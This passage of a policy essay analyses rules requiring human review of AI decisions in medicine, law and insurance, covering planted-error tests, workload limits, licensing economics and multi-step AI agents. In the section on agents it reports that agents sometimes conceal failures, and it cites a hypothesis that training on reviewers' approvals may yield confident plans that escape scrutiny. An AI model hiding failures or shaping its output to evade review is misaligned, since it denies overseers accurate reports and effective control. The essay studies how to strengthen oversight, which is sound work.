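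Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They want anyone who uses the phrase to state what the person does and what effect this has, and to show evidence. Many defenders of required review would similarly reply to Green that legislators should specify the review properly instead of abandoning it.

Green's own proposal is closer to this reply than his criticism suggests. He would make an agency show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. If that evidence is missing, Green would keep the system out of use, while a legislator who only tightens the review rule would let it run in the meantime. Green's position seems right for systems that take away benefits or liberty, where the people affected would be harmed if oversight failed. It is less persuasive for tasks such as checking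 debt files in Los Angeles, where human reviewers were already approving defective requests and law students with an AI assistant did better than students without it.

### What a stronger rule could require

A rule could make the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs on 199 people in 2021, and found that people using them followed wrong advice less often than people who received the AI's answer with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found another drawback in a 2022 experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

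Requiring reviewers to judge before they see the AI's result also loses much of the time that AI saves. Doctors have a reason to accept this, because mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. A reviewer could get round the rule by typing "normal" every time and then copying the AI. The nearest legal equivalent is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article. But both people start from the system's match, so neither judges first, and the law can exempt police and border authorities.

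Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to override a high-risk system's output, and the Right to Override Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect clinicians who do so. The main risk is that people will override correct outputs. An employer can allow overrides but discourage them, for instance by requiring a written explanation for every override and none for an approval. At Cigna, a reviewer could refuse fifty claims with one click but would have had to open a file to approve one of them on its merits. A rule could require that agreeing and disagreeing with a system take the same number of steps.

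Reviewers also need time, and one American law protects it by limiting their workload. In the 1980s, journalists found that some laboratories were rushing technicians through cervical smears and missing cancers. Congress responded with a law in 1988. Under its regulations, a technician who reads the slides by eye may examine no more than 100 in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows an average of nearly five minutes a slide. The laboratory must also have someone re-read at least 10% of the cases marked normal.

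A similar limit on insurers would be expensive but not ruinous. Spending two minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 10,000 hours instead of 100. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, that is $5 per refusal. Two minutes may still be too short to read a complicated file, and an insurer could avoid the limit by relabelling medical refusals as billing problems. One of the patients who sued Cigna said it had refused her claim because the billing code was "missing or invalid", and a cap on medical refusals would probably not cover that.

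Software can easily log review times and override rates, and Cigna already had the figures that embarrassed it. But these logs can mislead, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A low override rate may mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking its output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge staff. The Right to Override Act addresses part of that risk by restricting the sharing of a named clinician's override record.

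The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also name the people who verified each match. Neither duty gives the affected person a copy, which patients who sue insurers badly need. Insurers have sometimes denied that an algorithm handled the claims, which is difficult to disprove, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. Three of the six people who sued Cigna lost most of their legal claims because a company medical officer swore that its PxDx algorithm had not processed their bills, and they had no evidence against this. The two sides would not need to argue about this if every refusal letter stated which software assessed the claim, who reviewed it and for how long.

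Planted errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes, which logs cannot show. Airports already do this by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of bags, and EU aviation security rules set standards for the software. At $20 a review, testing someone on 30 planted cases would cost about $600, plus the work of preparing them. The system must withdraw each planted error before it reaches a patient or client, even if the reviewer approves it. A company that tests its own staff could plant obvious mistakes or warn people in advance, so a regulator should choose the cases. The same American laboratory rules require people who read cervical smears to pass a yearly test on slides with known answers. No AI law covered so far requires anything similar.

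Most of these measures depend more on the organisation than on the reviewer, since a doctor cannot set their own caseload or redesign the software. The AI Act will require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. California's AB 1979 requires organisations to take reasonable steps to preserve professional judgement. In practice, either duty could be reduced to an annual training video. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that deployers drop targets that reward volume, and that nobody should approve a decision they benefit from. The clinicians in Medicare's WISeR pilot would fail that test, because their employers earn a share of the money saved by refusals.

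### Batch approval under AB 1979

AB 1979 does not mention batch approval. If a nurse accepts fifty AI-drafted assessments with one click, a California hospital can argue that she could have opened any of them and so kept the ability to use her judgement, which is all the law requires.

A court might disagree, since Drozd read a law that reserves refusals to licensed professionals as requiring more than a button press, and a judge could read AB 1979's ban on AI performing licensed functions "independently" the same way. But regulators would have to bring a case first, and the Cigna suit shows how long that can take. The legislature could settle this by adding that a professional may not approve AI output for more than one patient in a single action. This would add a few seconds per patient. A nurse could still click fifty times in a minute, so the rule would need to be combined with a log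 or planted errors.

### Testing for compliance

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether an organisation has met an oversight duty: a checklist audit and an experiment. In an audit, the auditor checks, for example, whether the overseer has had training on automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. Audits are cheap and a small firm can prepare for them, but Cigna might have passed one. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers count how many bad outputs they catch and correct. Experiments measure whether oversight works, which is the law's aim, but they need specialist staff, and results from one hospital may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them as software and staff change.

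Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. That may be too cautious, because an experiment meant only to expose rubber-stamping can be small. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 61% and 92%. That range is too wide to rank good reviewers, but the test would still expose someone who signs without reading, who would catch almost none. Given what Evans and colleagues found, the regulator should hide the test cases in the reviewer's ordinary queue and keep them rare. At one planted error in 50 cases, a reviewer who handles 100 cases a day would meet 30 of them in three working weeks.

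Some oversight duties are hard to test. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, but there is no agreed pass mark for awareness. A regulator would do better to measure how often overseers follow wrong advice from the AI. Fairness is even harder to test because its definitions conflict, so an overseer can satisfy one while violating another.

### AI agents that take many steps

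Most rules on human review are written for one AI output and one decision, but AI agents carry out long sequences of actions. An insurer's agent might read a patient's records, request a missing scan, look up the coverage policy, draft a refusal and send it. If a case takes 40 steps, each right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, about a third of cases will contain at least one error. A person who spent 20 seconds approving each step would need about 13 minutes per case, and would soon start approving steps without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue".

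One alternative is to require approval only for actions that are serious or hard to undo, such as sending the refusal. But the summary that the doctor approves at the end may not show an early mistake, such as overlooking a note about a failed treatment. Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar gap when software eliminates most applicants before a person chooses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent finish a natural unit of work and then show all its changes together. They also recommend checking what the agent reports against the raw log, because agents sometimes conceal failures.

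Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish reviewers by how much they can change. Some can only accept the result or stop the process, some choose among options at the end, and some exchange information with the system repeatedly. Chiodo and colleagues think repeated exchange offers the most safety, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. If a doctor and an AI agent have gone back and forth ten times over a treatment plan, a court may struggle to say whose mistake harmed the patient.

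Developers may also train agents on their users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed plans, and reviewers will then check even less. Their paper does not test this hypothesis. A regulator could do so by planting the same errors before and after each update and comparing how many reviewers catch.

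## Shortages, prices and access: the case against required review

Time limits and planted errors make reviewers more careful, but they also slow each case, so each reviewer serves fewer people. As a result, some people wait longer, pay more or go without. Critics of required review argue that these losses can outweigh the benefit of catching errors. Much of their evidence predates today's AI because it comes from decades of economic research on professional licensing.

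### People who get no help

Low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026). The figure comes from the 2021 survey behind *The Justice Gap* (2022), so it predates ChatGPT. Legal aid groups that the corporation funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help, or close to two million applicants, according to its *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*. The corporation wants Congress to raise its funding from $540 million to $2.14 billion so that these groups can accept them, an increase of about $800 per extra person. The White House has instead proposed ending the grants.

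Patients can usually find a doctor, but they have to wait for an appointment. The average wait was 31 days across six specialties in 15 large American cities, according to the *2025 Survey of Physician Appointment Wait Times* (2025) by AMN Healthcare, a staffing firm that profits from shortages. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) gives a figure of 21 days for 2004. It also reports 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 Americans, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In schools, the Learning Policy Institute, a research group, counted more than 400,000 teaching posts in 2025, about one in eight, that were empty or held by someone without full certification for the job.

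For many people, the alternative to unreviewed AI is no help at all. Suppose a chatbot gives tenants the right advice 85% of the time. A tenant with nobody else to ask gains on average unless a wrong answer does more than 5.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good (0.85/0.15). In Los Angeles debt cases, where few defendants respond, bad advice would seldom leave a defendant much worse off than not responding. But a patient with chest pain who would otherwise have gone to hospital has far more to lose from being wrongly reassured.

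Some people who use AI for health advice can't get to a doctor, while others use it in place of a visit they would have made. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a Gallup survey from late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health advice in the past month, 14% said they could not pay for a doctor and 16% said they could not get to see one. Among users earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% said they could not pay. But 14% of users had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. Some of those visits were presumably unnecessary, though the survey can't show how many.

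Licensing rules don't stop anyone from asking a chatbot at home, and about a fifth of American adults use one for free or cheap health information, according to a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026). A review requirement mostly restricts steps with legal effect, such as issuing a prescription or representing a tenant in court.

The shortages also have other causes, and removing the reviewer is not the only way to ease them. American medical schools that award the MD degree had 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025. Gottlieb and Nicholson trace part of the shortage to a 1981 forecast of 145,000 surplus doctors, after which Congress ended its subsidies to medical schools. Admitting more students would help, but not soon enough for people waiting now.

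Waits are also worse in some fields than in others. The average wait for a family doctor was 20.3 days in 2009 and 20.6 in 2022, although forecasters had predicted a shortage since at least 2006. It reached 23.5 days in 2025, still well below the average for all six specialties. Gottlieb and Nicholson attribute the difference partly to nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can do much of a family doctor's work. White House economists argue that the country has more doctors per head than ever but that federal rules have misdirected where they practise, according to Health Capital Topics' *Trump Administration's 2026 Economic Report Targets Physician Markets* (2026). The access argument is therefore strongest for legal aid and specialist care, and weaker for family medicine.

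### What licensing does to prices and quality

Requiring a licensed reviewer ties the cost of an AI service to the cost of licensed labour. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compares similar workers in states that license different jobs. Texas licenses opticians, for example, and Louisiana does not. The paper finds that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15% and cuts the number of people working in it by 29%. Customers pay more but also value the service more, which offsets about 80% of the price rise. Licensing reduces the total value that workers and customers get from the occupation by about 12%. Workers bear 70% of that loss, because higher wages cover only about 60% of the cost of the required training.

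The 12% figure is poor evidence against requiring a doctor's review, because it describes jobs that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas write that their main findings are uninformative about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. They also found that customers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. Extending that trend to universally licensed jobs, they estimate that licensing raises what customers are willing to pay by 50%, enough to make it worthwhile overall. That extrapolation is also shaky, since no state has unlicensed doctors to compare with. A legislator could also accept that doctors need licences but doubt that a doctor must check every AI output.

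Acemoglu and colleagues read the wider research as showing that licensing raises prices and has, at best, mixed effects on quality. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, lists studies with conflicting results in its *Appendix C*. A 1986 study of estate agents found that licensing had a positive effect on consumer complaints, while a 2008 study in New York found that certifying teachers had no effect on pupils' test scores. If certified teachers don't teach noticeably better, a rule that only a certified teacher may review an AI tutor needs some other justification. In *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) used surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6–19% more than comparable unlicensed ones.

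### Who asks for the rule

Professionals have a reason to ask for rules that raise their pay. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces the regulation of more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. Across nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after a state professional association was founded. States were also more likely to regulate an occupation after immigration increased competition in it. AI brings new competition, so professions will probably seek regulation in response.

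Safety mattered as well. Carollo and colleagues found that states regulated occupations earlier and more often when a mistake could seriously harm a customer. Economists call an alliance between people who support a rule for moral reasons and people who profit from it "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that supported limits on alcohol. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) applies the phrase to licensing.

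Both motives appear in the lobbying over the Californian bills. Therapists' associations backed SB 903, which would have required their approval of AI decisions, but the California Medical Association opposed the early wording of AB 1979, which would have restricted its own members' use of AI. A profession gains most from a rule that lets its members use AI as they like and stops anyone from offering it without them. The final AB 1979 comes close to that. A legislator could test a profession's motives by offering it the exclusive right to sign off on AI decisions, on condition that reviewers are tested with planted errors and limited in how many cases they handle per hour. A profession that cares mainly about safety has little reason to refuse those conditions.

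### Rules that outlast their reason

A review requirement that is sensible when a legislature passes it can be wasteful a few years later. In the experiment with Wikipedia statements, the researchers estimated that the share worth sending to people fell by more than two-thirds once a model about two years newer replaced GPT-4o. A law that had fixed the earlier share would now require people to review more than three times as many cases as accuracy justified.

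Carollo and colleagues found that states rarely repealed licensing laws and eventually replaced more than half of their milder schemes, such as registration, with licensing. A 2015 review by Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found that states had stopped licensing an occupation only eight times in 40 years. States loosen rules more often than they repeal them, but slowly. Since 1984, only 27 of the 50 states have let nurse practitioners diagnose and treat patients without a doctor's supervision. Rebecca Allensworth, a legal scholar who wrote a book on licensing boards, argues in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that the boards' slowness to adapt to technology limits the public's access to valuable services.

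So far, rules on AI have changed much faster, often towards less review. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they applied to anyone, and California rewrote AB 1979 several times in six months. But few jobs depended on those rules yet. Repeal will be harder once hospitals employ thousands of reviewers to comply with a statute. Negligence law has less of this problem because the duty to keep a reviewer can lapse without a repeal.

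### Hours per case

Health care accounts for about 18% of American GDP and education about 6%, and Acemoglu and colleagues describe productivity growth in both as notoriously slow. Required review limits how much AI can raise productivity in these sectors. If the human part of a case takes a share *s* of the hours the whole case used to take, each professional can handle at most 1/*s* times as many cases, however fast the software is. For example, if a lawyer needs five hours to defend a tenant against eviction but only one to review an AI's work on the same case, the lawyer can help at most five times as many tenants. A better AI will not raise that limit unless the review gets shorter.

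Handling five times as many cases, with an hour's review of each, would still be a great improvement. Legal aid groups that turn away 49% of eligible applicants would need about twice their present capacity to accept everyone (1/0.51), so AI that halved the hours per case, including a lawyer's review, would be enough. Meeting the whole need would take much more. If only 8% of legal problems now get enough help, and all problems take about the same time, lawyers would need to handle roughly 12 times as many. An hour's review of each case would then be too slow, and some people would have to rely on AI that no lawyer had checked.

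### Less expensive reviewers

A state can also cut the cost of review by letting lower-paid people do it. Nurse practitioners earn about $129,000 a year on average, and primary care doctors $265,000–326,000, according to Gottlieb and Nicholson. Arizona and Utah already license non-lawyers to give limited advice in fields such as family law. *Automating Licensed Professions* (Workman, 2026) reports that Tennessee's Supreme Court has asked for public comment on reforming the regulation of legal services.

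This is why Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to loosen licensing, even though they favour AI that works alongside people. They expect AI to let nurse practitioners do some of what doctors do now, and paralegals some of what lawyers do. They also expect doctors and lawyers to resist, as the American Medical Association has for decades resisted a wider role for nurse practitioners. In the tutoring trial where an AI suggested what tutors could say next, the pupils of the lowest-rated tutors gained most, which fits this argument.

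However, a less experienced reviewer may miss more of the AI's mistakes, as less experienced radiologists did when they received wrong suggestions about mammograms. A state that lets nurses approve AI treatment plans could test them with planted errors to find out which plans they can safely judge.

Wider competition can also lower standards among existing professionals. In *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, Currie, Li and Schnell studied changes in the law that let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs without a doctor's involvement. General practitioners responded by prescribing more opioids and anti-anxiety drugs, and more often prescribed the two together, against guidelines. They were probably trying to keep patients from going elsewhere. Companies whose AI prescribers compete for customers would have the same incentive, and Doctronic's co-founder has already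 spoken of tuning its system to approve more requests.

### Who gets the savings

The argument from price depends on cheaper services reaching patients and clients. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that firms automate only to raise output. A firm whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere can gain by making them replaceable, even if the automated process is less productive, because the owners keep a larger share. They cite one study that found firms targeting such highly paid tasks for automation, but it was not about hospitals or law firms, so for medicine and law this remains a plausible worry without direct evidence.

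Patients have some reason to doubt that dropping required review would lower what they pay. Gottlieb and Nicholson report that health systems now employ 55% of American doctors, that only 12% practise alone, and that ownership of medical practices has become more concentrated, which is associated with higher prices for private insurers. A hospital with few rivals could drop its reviewers and charge the same. Requiring it to keep them would not lower its prices either, but competition can, as can a public payer that cuts its fees. In Utah, where Doctronic sells prescription renewals for a few dollars, patients seem to be getting some of the saving.

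### Gans's criticism

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects that expertise is valuable largely because it is scarce. If AI gives a nurse some of a doctor's skills, the nurse may earn more, but the doctor's skills become less scarce and their price falls. Gans points out that education has the same effect. People who could read earned a premium until universal schooling removed it, yet nobody calls schools anti-worker. He also doubts that a doctor would regard looser licensing as a pro-worker policy.

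Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this. They say that technologies that spread expertise have mixed effects, and that only technologies that create new human tasks are unambiguously good for workers. But Gans's point is a problem for anyone who defends required review as a way to protect professionals, because a rule that keeps lawyers' incomes up by keeping their work scarce cannot also make legal help cheap.

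Rising demand could soften that choice. If AI halved the price of a will and more than twice as many people bought one, lawyers would earn more from wills in total. Many people who need legal help go without it, but many of them could not afford even half the present price, so lawyers would gain from serving them only if the public paid.

*The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that designing technology around present jobs can lock in today's assumptions about work. Its example is the cash machine, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. The paper also asks what market failure such policies would correct. In medicine, law and education there is one, because clients struggle to judge the quality of the service they get. That justifies having someone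 check the service, but a regulator that tests the AI itself might cost less than a reviewer on every case.

### Wanting a human to decide

Some people want a person to decide, however accurate the software is. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), 62.9% of 1,000 adults surveyed in May 2026 said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. AI has improved, but the share of Americans open to its use in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in a poll by SSRS (2026).

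In experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people consider a hearing before a machine less fair than one before a human judge. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Some decisions came from a person, some from an algorithm, and some from a person who saw the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The last arrangement closed the fairness gap with human decisions, even when the person barely scrutinised the recommendation, but only partly among Black liberal participants. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, got a similar result with 264 people.

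These findings support having a human in the decision but not requiring careful review, since a judge who signs without reading would satisfy most participants. Chen and colleagues warn that nominal oversight could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The preference isn't universal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes an American study where people from racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* reports that over 60% of British and German participants chose an AI over a person to make decisions about redistribution, although participants found the AI's decisions less fair and less satisfying. Most of these people were judging other people's hypothetical cases, and someone facing prison might feel differently.

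If the aim is to respect what people want, giving them a choice works better than requiring review for those who would rather have a quick answer.

### Rules that answer both sides

A legislature could exempt AI services from review when no professional is available. The hard part is deciding when none is available, particularly as White House economists consider the federal maps of doctor shortages out of date. The test is simpler in legal aid, because a letter turning down an eligible applicant already shows that the applicant has no lawyer. The letter could entitle the applicant to an approved AI service that drafts and files documents without a lawyer's review.

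This would create two standards of service, with poorer people getting the unreviewed one. Gottlieb and Nicholson argue that a lack of cheaper, lower-quality care is likely to hurt low-income patients most, and the same reasoning applies to law. But an exemption might weaken the case for legal aid, which the White House already wants to stop funding. A state could guard against that by publishing the outcomes of exempted cases alongside those of cases that lawyers handled.

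A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which can remove rules that are no longer needed. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing* recommends such clauses for licensing and cites Idaho, Nebraska and Ohio as examples. Many states adopted sunset reviews of their licensing boards from the late 1970s onwards, but Thornton and Timmons found only eight occupations that had been delicensed. The professions lobby at every renewal, and few others take part. To make renewal less automatic, the law could let a review rule continue only where tests with planted errors showed that reviewers with AI did better than the AI alone. The regulator would also need the power to restore review quickly, because a bad software update could arrive just after the rule had lapsed.

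The Center for Growth and Opportunity also suggests replacing mandatory licences with voluntary certification. For AI, this could mean that anyone may sell unreviewed advice, but only services with a qualified reviewer may call themselves "doctor-reviewed". Patients could then decide whether the review was worth the extra cost. They would still have trouble judging the quality of the review, so services using the label would need to be inspected.

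A right to a human on request would leave the choice to the person affected. Europe has a limited version in Article 22 of the GDPR, under which a person subject to a fully automated decision allowed because of a contract or their consent can demand human intervention and contest the result. Americans seem likely to want something similar. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report that 63% would like more say over whether AI is used in their care, and 21% are comfortable with the say they have. That question was about AI in general, though, not human review of particular decisions.

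Review on request is also cheap. If each review cost $20 and one person in ten asked for one, the average cost would be $2 per case. The results of the Texas re-marking requests suggest that people who ask are more likely than average to have a real complaint.

But people can ask for human review only if they know that software made the decision. In the Pew survey, 46% of adults were unsure whether a doctor had ever used AI in their care, so every decision would need to come with a notice and a free, simple way to respond. Cigna counted on few patients appealing. Review on request also works better for refusals than for reassuring results. A patient who is denied an operation knows that something may be wrong, but one whose scan the AI has wrongly cleared has no reason to ask. Only a reviewer who checks a sample of the cleared scans would find the mistake.
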